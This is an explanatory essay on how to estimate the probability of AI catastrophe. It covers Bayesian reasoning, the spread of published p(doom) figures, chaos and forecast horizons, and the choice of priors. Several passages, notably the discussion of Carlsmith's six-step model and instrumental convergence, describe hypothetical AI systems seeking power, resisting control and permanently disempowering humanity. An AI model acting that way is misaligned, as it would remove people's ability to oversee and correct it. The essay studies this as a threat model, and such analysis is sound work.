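# Standards of evidence for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe

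## Background: credences, evidence and four claims that get confused

The probability of AI catastrophe, informally called p(doom), is someone's estimate of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause terrible and irreversible harm. AI researchers have shared such estimates with one another for years. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that millions of other people learned of them in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%.

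"Doom" can refer to either AI catastrophe or AI extinction. In an AI catastrophe, AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. AI extinction is the narrower case in which AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Every extinction is also a catastrophe, so a person's probability of extinction by a given date should not be higher than their probability of catastrophe by that date.

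An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash this year by counting crashes among similar drivers. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no comparable record of civilizations that built superhuman AI, and has to rely on arguments instead. Some people argue that capable systems will tend to seek power and that companies will deploy them anyway. Others argue that several steps in this story are doubtful and that people will catch the failures in time. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

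### Credence and evidence in numbers

A credence is the probability a person gives a claim in the light of what they know. Odds carry the same information in another form: the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The prior is the credence before taking some piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. What gets a person from one to the other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

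posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the smoke alarm goes off in a block of flats. Fires are rare, say one evening in 1,000, so the prior odds of a fire are 1 to 999. The alarm sounds in 95% of fires. It also sounds on 1% of evenings without a fire, mostly because of toast. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.01, or 95, which makes the posterior odds 95 to 999 and the credence about 9%. So the alarm is strong evidence, and there is still probably no fire. Then a resident smells smoke in the stairwell. If that smell is 20 times as likely with a fire as without one, the odds rise to 1,900 to 999 and the credence to about 66%. (The 20 has to take into account that the alarm has already sounded. If burnt toast explains the alarm and the smell equally well, the smell adds very little.)

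This arithmetic doesn't require a repeatable event, and many people distrust it for that reason. Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He asks for the chance of heads from a fair coin, then from a coin biased in an unknown direction, then from an unknown process whose outcomes someone has sorted blindly into "heads" and "tails". The answer is 50% each time, though the person answering knows a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the last. In his view, a credence expresses how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and how much thought or evidence went into it is a fair but separate question.

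Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants analysts to ask that separate question every time. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by the visible faces, the chance of a star is 1/3. But only one face in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a probability of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Up to four faces could have one, so the upper limit, which he calls Plausibility, is 4/6. A single probability hides the gap between the two. An expert's 25% for AI extinction might mean 0.25 parts evidence for, 0.75 against and no ignorance. It might also mean 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, since 0.001 is a quarter of the 0.004 that is evidence. Alexander could accept all of this, but he and Lohn disagree about whether asking for one number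 is useful when ignorance dominates.

### Four claims

When someone waves away a p(doom) figure, they may mean any of the following:

- The probability starts out low, so it would take a lot of evidence to raise it.
- The estimates people have published are unreliable.
- Nobody can estimate the probability at all.
- We may treat the risk as zero.

Only the last of the four claims is a reason to ignore the subject, and it doesn't follow from the other three. A low starting probability can still lead to an estimate well above zero. Alexander starts low because most technologies have not destroyed the world, but ends at 20% by 2100. Someone can distrust every published estimate and still think the danger is real, because a bad measurement of a risk doesn't change its size. Someone who believes that no estimate is possible can still want precautions. Calling the starting probability low doesn't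 imply that estimation is impossible, and the two claims are hard to reconcile, since "low" is already a rough estimate.

David Thorstad, a philosopher and persistent critic of arguments for existential risk, gives the clearest version of the low-starting-point view. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, considers several claims about the long-term future, including that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk which people can tractably reduce. He says that these claims are not very plausible in advance and that their defenders have not offered enough evidence to move him. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises the second objection against the argument that AI agents will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He finds none of the leading defences of that thesis strong enough. He is asking for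 evidence, which could in principle be provided. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the writers he criticises, objects in the comments to the 2025 essay that "inconclusive" is far from negligible, because a 1% chance still matters when enough is at stake. Thorstad's position therefore depends a good deal on how low a probability he assigns to these claims.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor a dependable theory to work from, and that governments should not act on the resulting estimates. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, and they grant that it may be too late by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk arrives. Hinton makes a looser version of this complaint about unreliable estimates. He told CNN that anybody who estimates such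 probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), though he still gives estimates.

Commentators who think the probability can't be estimated often don't dismiss the risk either. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) calls the chance of AI killing humanity "completely unquantifiable" but adds that it would be unwise to discount the fear completely. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) is harsher about the numbers, which it treats as more or less guesswork, but does not dismiss the warnings.

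*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, a 2026 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, confuses several of these claims. It quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions, and it concludes that AI is not about to extinguish anyone. Vermeer's remark doesn't support that conclusion, because if the assumptions are untestable, reassuring forecasts have the same problem. Alexander calls the jump from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. The commentary's better argument is that Vermeer and his colleagues looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering and found that each route to extinction requires human action and faces serious obstacles. This supports only a low probability, and the RAND researchers themselves wrote that extinction threats "cannot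 be ruled out".

### How far individual estimates spread

The most informative comparison is from 2021, because everyone in it answered the same question. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the route to disaster into six steps, gave each a probability conditional on the ones before, and multiplied them. He gave 65% to the relevant kind of AI becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to people having strong incentives to build it, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in high-impact ways, 40% to humanity losing all power as a result, and 95% to that loss being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, which Carlsmith calls highly unstable and subjective.

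Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on Carlsmith's report, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists their probabilities beside his. Thorstad's was 0.00002%, or one in five million. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who distrusted the method of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, put it above 77%. These two estimates, based on the same report, differ by a factor of nearly four million.

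Almost all of the gap between Thorstad's total and Carlsmith's comes from two steps. On the difficulty of building safe systems, Thorstad gave 0.1% and Carlsmith gave 40%. On humanity losing power, Thorstad gave 0.5% and Carlsmith again gave 40%. Multiplied together, these two differences make a factor of 32,000. Thorstad gave a higher probability than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive by 2070 (75% against 65%).

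Both men later changed their minds about their figures. In a 2023 essay on how beliefs about AI risk should change over time, Carlsmith says he realised soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. He also reports that Thorstad had come to think one in five million "too generous", and that Thorstad was not convinced that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense. Carlsmith suspects that this doubt matters more to their disagreement than the number does. He is probably right, and it would be unfair to quote Thorstad's one in five million as a measurement.

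More recent figures come mostly from interviews and posts. Soares's estimate was still above 50% in October 2026, when Business Today quoted him in *'AI could end humanity in...'*. Hinton has given quite different estimates at different times. One from 2024, above 50%, appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book Soares co-wrote.

| Who | Estimate | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Source |
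|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | 20% | 2024 | AI destroys all humans | 2100 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Geoffrey Hinton | over 50% | 2024 | "the existential threat" | none reported | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | reported September 2026 | human extinction | none reported | Axios |
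| Elon Musk | around 20% | reported September 2026 | "doom" | none reported | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | reported September 2026 | "doom" | none reported | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | September 2026 | human extinction | ten years | Axios |
| Nate Soares | over 50% | October 2026 | humans no longer around | ten years | Business Today |

### Outcome, deadline and condition

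Most of the rows in that table can't be compared with one another. Amodei's 25% is for things going really, really badly, which could happen with nearly everyone still alive, so one person could hold both that estimate and Hubinger's 10%. Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a similar warning. Changing the outcome alone can change the estimate several-fold. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, notes that the domain experts in one forecasting study gave 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe. Even careful speakers blur the distinction between extinction and other bad outcomes. Benthall (2026) quotes another researcher's phrase, "the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and reasonably asks which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad.

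A forecast's deadline can change when people repeat it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his post correctly but a few lines later turns it into a chance of destruction "by 2030". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade", although the article itself has the right wording. The confusion may have begun with Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation started the affair, who had spoken of "the end of the decade". The change matters because, if the danger were the same every year, 10% over ten years from September 2026 would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030. Conversely, 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the ten years. The mismatch is worse if the danger grows as the systems improve.

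An estimate may also depend on a condition, which people leave out more often than the deadline. Carlsmith's 5% was the chance of catastrophe by 2070, whether or not anyone could build the relevant AI by then. He put the chance that someone could at 65%, so his chance of catastrophe given such AI was 5% divided by 65%, or nearly 8%. Two people who say 5% and 8% may therefore agree completely, if only the second is assuming that the AI can be built by 2070.

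Lohn thinks imprecise terms may account for some of the disagreement over AI risk, and the examples above support this. Imprecise terms can't account for all of it, since the 2021 reviewers estimated the probability of the same outcome by the same date and their estimates still differed by a factor of millions.

Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. It at least defines what is being forecast: AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause a given number of deaths, from a thousand up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of roughly a billion deaths below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Tetlock's usual remedy for vague predictions is to define the event, set a date and wait. Harford points out that waiting is not much use for testing extinction forecasts. It can test forecasts of the smaller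 disasters on the project's list, because there would be survivors to count the deaths.

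## Whether a question can be forecast at all: pinball, weather and planetary orbits

One argument that nobody can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe is that the future is too chaotic. Physicists have studied chaos for decades in systems whose laws they know but whose behaviour they still can't predict. Even for these systems, "unpredictable" has to specify which quantity, over what time and how precisely. For example, nobody can tell whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, though it's easy to predict that July there will be warmer than January.

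### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A forecaster who measures the starting state slightly wrongly will be further and further out as the time t increases:

error(t) = initial error × e^(λt)

Here λ (lambda) is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which errors grow. Errors double every 0.69/λ units of time. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, and solving the equation for that moment gives

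T = (1/λ) ln(tolerable error / initial error)

If the tolerable error is about as large as the quantity's ordinary variation, T is roughly the forecast horizon, the time beyond which a forecast does no better than the long-run average.

If errors double every day and the forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one, the forecast horizon is about 10 days. Making the instruments ten times more accurate raises the ratio of tolerable to initial error to 10,000 and extends the horizon to 13.3 days. Another tenfold improvement extends it to 16.6 days. Each adds ln(10)/λ, or 3.3 doubling times, however accurate the instruments already were. By contrast, if a watch loses a steady amount each day, making it ten times as accurate lets its owner go ten times as long without resetting it. Because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the ratio, tolerating an error ten times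 larger extends it as much as measuring ten times more accurately.

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) give both formulas in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* and warn that they strictly hold only while both errors are very small. An error can't keep growing once it is as large as the system. The formulas also fail for the weather, for a less obvious reason.

### Pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates the growth rate for a simplified pinball machine. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand at the corners of a triangle, with a gap L of 5 cm between any two. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball bounces perfectly, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

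Suppose the ball is a small distance d off its planned path when it reaches a disk. Because the disk is round, the surface where the ball hits is tilted by an angle of at least d/R from the surface at the planned point. The bounce doubles this angle, so the actual and planned paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, at least a distance L away, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce and by a factor of at least 5^N after N bounces.

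If the launch is accurate to the width of an atom, 10^-10 m, then 12 bounces multiply the error by about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of one could miss it. A launch accurate to a millimetre reaches about the same error after two bounces, so making the launch ten million times more accurate lets the player predict only ten more bounces. Heninger thinks Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents any further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain, which ruins the prediction after a similar number of bounces. More intelligence wouldn't help either, since the geometry is already easy.

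This limit applies to predicting the ball's position to within a couple of centimetres after a dozen bounces among these disks. Other questions about pinball are easy to answer, such as whether a professional is likely to beat a beginner. Heninger notes that professionals mostly keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it with the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers.

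### Weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave the butterfly effect its name in a 1972 talk. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) recounts what he meant: errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in the individual clouds inside it double faster, and errors in eddies smaller than the clouds double faster still. Because all these motions affect one another, an error in an eddy eventually grows large enough to affect the forecast of the whole storm.

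If three-day doubling were the whole story, every tenfold improvement in observations would add ten days to the forecast, without end. Lorenz had argued in 1969 that it wouldn't. Palmer illustrates the argument with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes, treats the air inside each box as uniform, and forecasts storms accurately for seven days. Meteorologists then buy a bigger computer and halve the width of the boxes. The remaining errors are now in smaller motions. If errors there double twice as fast, the improvement adds three and a half days. The next halving adds one and three-quarters. Even with infinitely small boxes the total is

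7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

The simple formula has no such limit, and Valadão and colleagues point out that it contradicts Lorenz's claim. The formula applies to errors smaller than the smallest swirls in the air, and any practical weather forecast starts with far larger errors. Palmer admits that nobody has proved the finite limit from the equations of fluid motion.

Computer experiments roughly agree with Lorenz. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which reducing starting errors to a tenth of today's extended skilful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Forecasts from a good model are now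 skilful for about nine days, so the gain is closer to six days than ten.

Meteorologists handle this uncertainty by running an ensemble, typically of 50 forecasts from almost identical starting states. If 40 of the 50 produce rain on Saturday, the chance of rain is roughly 80%. The two-week limit is only an average, and the spread of the forecasts shows how predictable the atmosphere is on a given day. According to Palmer, relief agencies now choose a threshold probability in advance and send food and shelter before a storm arrives if the ensemble's probability exceeds it.

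Climate averages can be forecast further ahead than daily weather because errors from the starting state eventually stop growing. Two forecasts with slightly different starting states drift apart only until they differ as much as two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere. Both still stay within the range of weather that the place and season allow. That range depends on sunlight, the oceans and the composition of the air, and hardly at all on where today's storms are. A forecast of average temperature in 2050 can be wrong because, for example, the model handles clouds badly or people emit more carbon dioxide than expected, but not because of a mistake about this morning's wind.

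#### Machine-learning models and the two-week limit

Newer weather models learn directly from about 40 years of past weather, and they now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. This once looked impossible. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that forecasting from data would take about 10^30 years of records. The studies behind such estimates assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a past day nearly identical to today. Neural networks don't need such a match, so the estimate applied only to that method, although people had taken it as a limit on all forecasting from data.

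These models mostly don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Palmer describes a test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig shrank the usual starting errors to a thousandth of their size. The tiny errors grew very quickly in a physics-based model, as Lorenz would have expected, but not in Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) discusses a later evaluation of GenCast, which produces a range of forecasts instead of one. GenCast also seems to underestimate error growth at very large and very small scales. This defect matters less for everyday forecasting than it might seem because, as Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match*, measurement errors are still so large that the butterfly effect is negligible by comparison.

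Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the defect is part of why the models forecast so well. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that advance the weather by different time steps. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grow slowly and forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grow fast, much as in a physics-based model, and forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. The team found the same trade-off in a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models given all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than models given only the slow variables at a coarse time step. Leaving out detail can help a forecaster who only needs the large motions, because a model with coarse data learns how small motions affect large ones on average without having to track the small motions and inherit their errors.

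Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit itself. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, another machine-learning model, for 732 dates and times in 2020 until its forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 longer runs, the forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and still measurably better than chance at 33 days. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the atmosphere is more predictable than Lorenz believed.

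The researchers used the outcome to choose the starting conditions, which, as they acknowledge, a real forecaster couldn't do. Some of the adjustments also compensate for GraphCast's faults: the same starting conditions cut the four-day error by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Hindsight doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because adjustments fitted to the first 14 days kept improving the forecast until nearly day 30. The result makes the theoretical limit less certain, but nobody can yet use it to forecast next month's storms.

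### Planetary orbits

The planets follow some of the best-tested equations in science, and the orbits of the inner ones are chaotic too. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, reports that an error in their positions grows tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 metres in 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the Earth's position would extend the forecast by 10 million years.

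That rules out predicting where the planets will be in a billion years, but it's still possible to estimate the chance that they will collide. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, roughly the time before the Sun becomes a red giant. The starting states differed slightly, but all were compatible with what astronomers know, so Laskar treats the runs as equally likely futures. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or fall into the Sun. In one run the disturbance spread to all the inner planets after about 3.4 billion years. In 201 slight variations of that run, the Earth was hit by Mars 29 times and by Venus 18 times.

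After 100 million years each run is only one possible path, so the forecast is the fraction of runs that end badly. Laskar had found in earlier work that over periods longer than 500 million years the shapes of the inner planets' orbits vary like a random walk and follow a simple statistical distribution, even though the individual orbits can't be predicted.

Other teams have checked the 1% figure. *Rare Event Sampling Improves Mercury Instability Statistics* (2021) puts the probability at 0.80% ± 0.18% from Laskar and Gastineau's simulations, and at 0.63% ± 0.20% from a separate set of 1,600 by Richard Zeebe. In *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022), Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues pooled their own simulations with earlier ones, for a total of 9,601, and found that the frequency of instability rises exponentially between 1.3 and 5 billion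 years from now. *Long-term instability of the inner Solar System* (2022) comes within a factor of two of the original 1% using several approximations to the equations. One of these gives a 0.025% chance that Mercury's orbit becomes dangerously elongated in the next two billion years, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.019% to 0.034%.

Those are very precise numbers for an event that has never happened, in a system whose exact course nobody can predict past 100 million years. They depend heavily on the equations being right, and running a model more times doesn't correct errors in its equations. When Laskar left out Einstein's general relativity and used Newton's laws alone, the probability of collisions within five billion years rose from 1% to 60%. Relativity changes the rate at which Mercury's orbit rotates by only about a ten-thousandth of a degree per year, but that keeps Mercury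 further out of step with Jupiter, whose repeated pull would otherwise stretch Mercury's orbit. Leaving something out can also make the risk look too low, as in *Long-term instability of the inner Solar System*, where the crudest approximation makes Mercury look much safer than it is.

### Forecasting outcomes and steering towards them

An outcome can be easier to forecast than the path to it, because many paths may lead to the same outcome. Mercury is therefore a counterexample to the common inference that nobody can put a probability on AI catastrophe because nobody can predict how the technology will develop. A forecaster might have no idea which company will build the first dangerous system, or when, and still have a defensible estimate of whether somebody will build one this century.

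Heninger used the example of a pinball machine to argue that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence, however great, because a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan to perform consistently well. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the idea to superintelligence, by which they mean an AI with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. They question the assumption that such a system would vastly outperform humans at almost everything.

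Critics replied that the professional pinball players in his own example refute his argument. Professionals do perform consistently well, by controlling the ball. A player who can correct the ball's course every second needs to predict only about a second ahead, and a player willing to cheat could also steer it with a magnet. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience* makes a similar point about asking an AI for advice, arguing that a capable system would come up with plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

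The critics are right that a player can win at pinball without predicting the ball's path far ahead. Heninger could answer that some goals can't be reached without going through chaotic dynamics, whatever the player does, and he may be right about some of them. But to get from this to a low probability of AI catastrophe, he would have to show that every route to catastrophe requires long-range prediction of something chaotic, and the pinball calculation doesn't come close to showing that. The critics' argument doesn't make catastrophe likely either, because people can also steer events by testing systems, correcting mistakes early and staying out of situations they don't understand. A forecaster has to judge whether people or AI systems will steer events better, which can't be worked out from a Lyapunov exponent.

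### What AI forecasters don't have

Laskar's method needs equations that describe how the system changes, a set of starting states that fit the observations, and a computer to run the equations forward from those states thousands of times. Astronomers have all of this for planets and asteroids. Nobody has equations for how AI systems, companies and governments will affect one another over the next 50 years, so forecasters can't use this method to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe.

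Carlsmith's six-step estimate also turns inputs into a probability, but the inputs are his own judgments. Varying them slightly and redoing the multiplication 2,501 times would show how uncertain Carlsmith is, not how often the world ends in catastrophe. Polling 50 experts has a similar weakness. The 50 forecasts in a weather ensemble share one tested model and start from different conditions, whereas 50 experts may each have a different untested theory of how the world works. Meteorologists can also check their probabilities by counting how often it rained on the days when they gave rain a 30% chance, but no such count is possible for AI extinction.

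Laskar's omission of relativity is a worrying precedent for forecasts of AI catastrophe. He knew which effect he had left out and could add it back, whereas a forecaster of AI catastrophe has certainly left things out without knowing what they are, or whether they would move the estimate from 1% to 60% or from 60% to 1%.

People also react to forecasts. A government that believes a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe may pass laws that reduce that chance, whereas Laskar's published probability has no effect on Mercury's orbit. An estimate for AI therefore has to include a guess about how people will respond to the danger, and perhaps to the estimate itself.

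Long-run climate averages can be forecast despite chaos, but only while the conditions that produce them hold or scientists can calculate the effect of a change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention simplified data-driven models that lack some variables and fail to reproduce how the system responds when outside conditions change. Superhuman AI would be a large change in conditions, so averages from the centuries before it may not apply afterward.

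A lack of equations is not evidence of chaos. Heninger could put the limit for pinball at 12 bounces because he had derived how fast errors grow and knew the smallest possible starting error. Nobody has measured how fast errors about AI grow, so a critic who says AI can't be forecast beyond 2030 has no comparable calculation to support that date. The critic might be right, but as the estimate of 10^30 years of weather records illustrates, confident claims of impossibility need checking too, starting with which method and which quantity they are about.

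## Choosing a starting probability

Forecasters have no equations for calculating the probability of AI catastrophe, so they usually get a starting probability by counting similar past cases, spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes, or breaking the catastrophe into steps and estimating each one. With each method, the answer depends heavily on a choice the forecaster makes before doing any arithmetic, such as which cases count as similar or how finely to divide the outcomes.

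### Past inventions and past species

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster counts as similar enough to supply a base rate, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander offers two reference classes for AI catastrophe. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. But about a dozen times, he says, a thinking species has given rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. That makes the base rate about 100%. He adds that people on the forum LessWrong call this game "reference class tennis" and refuse to play it. (He has played it since, in reaching his 2024 estimate of 20%.)

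Neither record justifies a flat 0% or 100%. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, says that if something has happened s times in n cases, the chance of it happening in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For inventions this gives 1/102, or about 1%. For successor species, if the dozen means exactly 12, it gives 13/14, or about 93%. The correction makes both numbers more sensible but barely narrows the gap between them.

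A forecaster can't choose between the classes by counting cases, because a hundred irrelevant cases are still irrelevant. Averaging the classes is no better, since anyone who dislikes the result can add another class, such as past predictions of the end of the world, all of which have failed. The zero for inventions also has a weakness, in that nobody would be around to list an invention that had killed everyone. A forecaster can at least count inventions that killed millions of people, because survivors could record them.

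It can help to ask why the past cases turned out as they did and whether the same reasons apply to AI. One reason inventions haven't killed everyone is that they don't resist attempts to control them. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. An AI system with bad objectives might resist attempts to control it. If future systems are like that, the record of inventions is a poor guide to them.

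The record of species has problems too. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. Australopithecines likewise didn't design *Homo habilis*. Carlsmith also notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. And a species can disappear by evolving into its successor rather than being wiped out by it, which may be what happened in some of Alexander's dozen cases.

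A forecaster who finds some merit in both classes can weight them. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI belongs with the successor species, and a 95% chance that it belongs with the inventions, gets

0.05 × 93% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 5.6%

A 20% weight on the successor species gives an answer of about 19%. The formula doesn't determine the weight, but choosing one depends on questions people can investigate, such as whether AI systems pursue goals of their own and how well developers can shape those goals. If the argument that AI systems will seek power helped to set the weight, using it later as new evidence would count it twice.

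Alexander concludes that using base rates is no easier than any other way of thinking about the problem, since somebody still has to argue for one reference class over another. That seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and think no past cases are similar enough to use. Alexander's conclusion is also an objection to people on both sides who quote a base rate as though choosing it required no argument.

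### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

If no past case is suitable, a forecaster might try to start without one. Alexander says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", in which the important words are nonsense. This applies what philosophers call the principle of indifference, the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another.

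If every possibility gets an equal probability, the answer depends on how someone lists the possibilities, so it can change without any new information about AI. If the list is "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies", extinction gets 50%. Splitting the second item into "there are survivors, but AI has killed a great many people or taken control for good" and "neither of these happens" makes three possibilities, so extinction gets 33% and catastrophe of any kind gets 67%. Splitting the good outcome into "nobody builds superhuman AI" and "somebody builds it and things go well" lowers extinction to 25% and catastrophe to 50%.

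Applying the 50% rule for total ignorance separately to each statement leads to contradictions. If AI catastrophe and AI extinction each get 50%, a catastrophe with survivors gets 0%, because every extinction is also a catastrophe. Similarly, the rule gives a 50% chance of a catastrophe between 2030 and 2100, but applying it to each of those seven decades, assuming civilization reaches it, gives 1 − 0.5^7, or more than 99%, for the whole period.

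Alexander recognizes this problem in someone else's argument. The economist Tyler Cowen had called existential risk from AI a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", which Alexander takes to mean that dying is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures. In reply, he imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens may want to study us, buy uranium, or colonize Venus, and an imaginative person could list a hundred such stories and put the chance that the aliens kill us at 1%. Alexander objects that the stories aren't equally likely or equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" includes far more possibilities than a story in which their religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years.

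That objection is correct, and it also applies to a two-item list, since "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies" aren't equally specific either. The 50% rule is safest when the possibilities are truly symmetric, as with a coin biased in an unknown direction, where swapping heads and tails would change nothing a person knows. Perhaps it also works for bloxors, since nobody knows enough about them to draw up a different list. But anyone who understands the words "AI catastrophe" is not totally ignorant of the subject.

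Alexander doesn't follow the rule himself. In the same post, after thinking about it a lot, he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. He seems to want the rule mainly as a challenge to people who plead ignorance and then behave as though the risk were tiny. That challenge is fair, because calling the risk tiny is a claim about AI that ignorance doesn't support, though ignorance doesn't support a probability of 50% either.

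### Breaking the event into steps

Carlsmith's six-step estimate doesn't require a single reference class or a list of equally likely outcomes. Each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the probabilities is valid.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks which bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
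| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

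Carlsmith's estimates depend heavily on their conditions. He gives the trillion-dollar step 65% because he is already assuming that people badly want these systems and that safe ones are much harder to build. He leaves the other 35% mainly because smaller failures may already have frightened people into acting, the systems' abilities and planning horizons may be limited, and the people involved have strong incentives to avoid mistakes on that scale. He gives the next step only 40%, since a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of losing control of the world.

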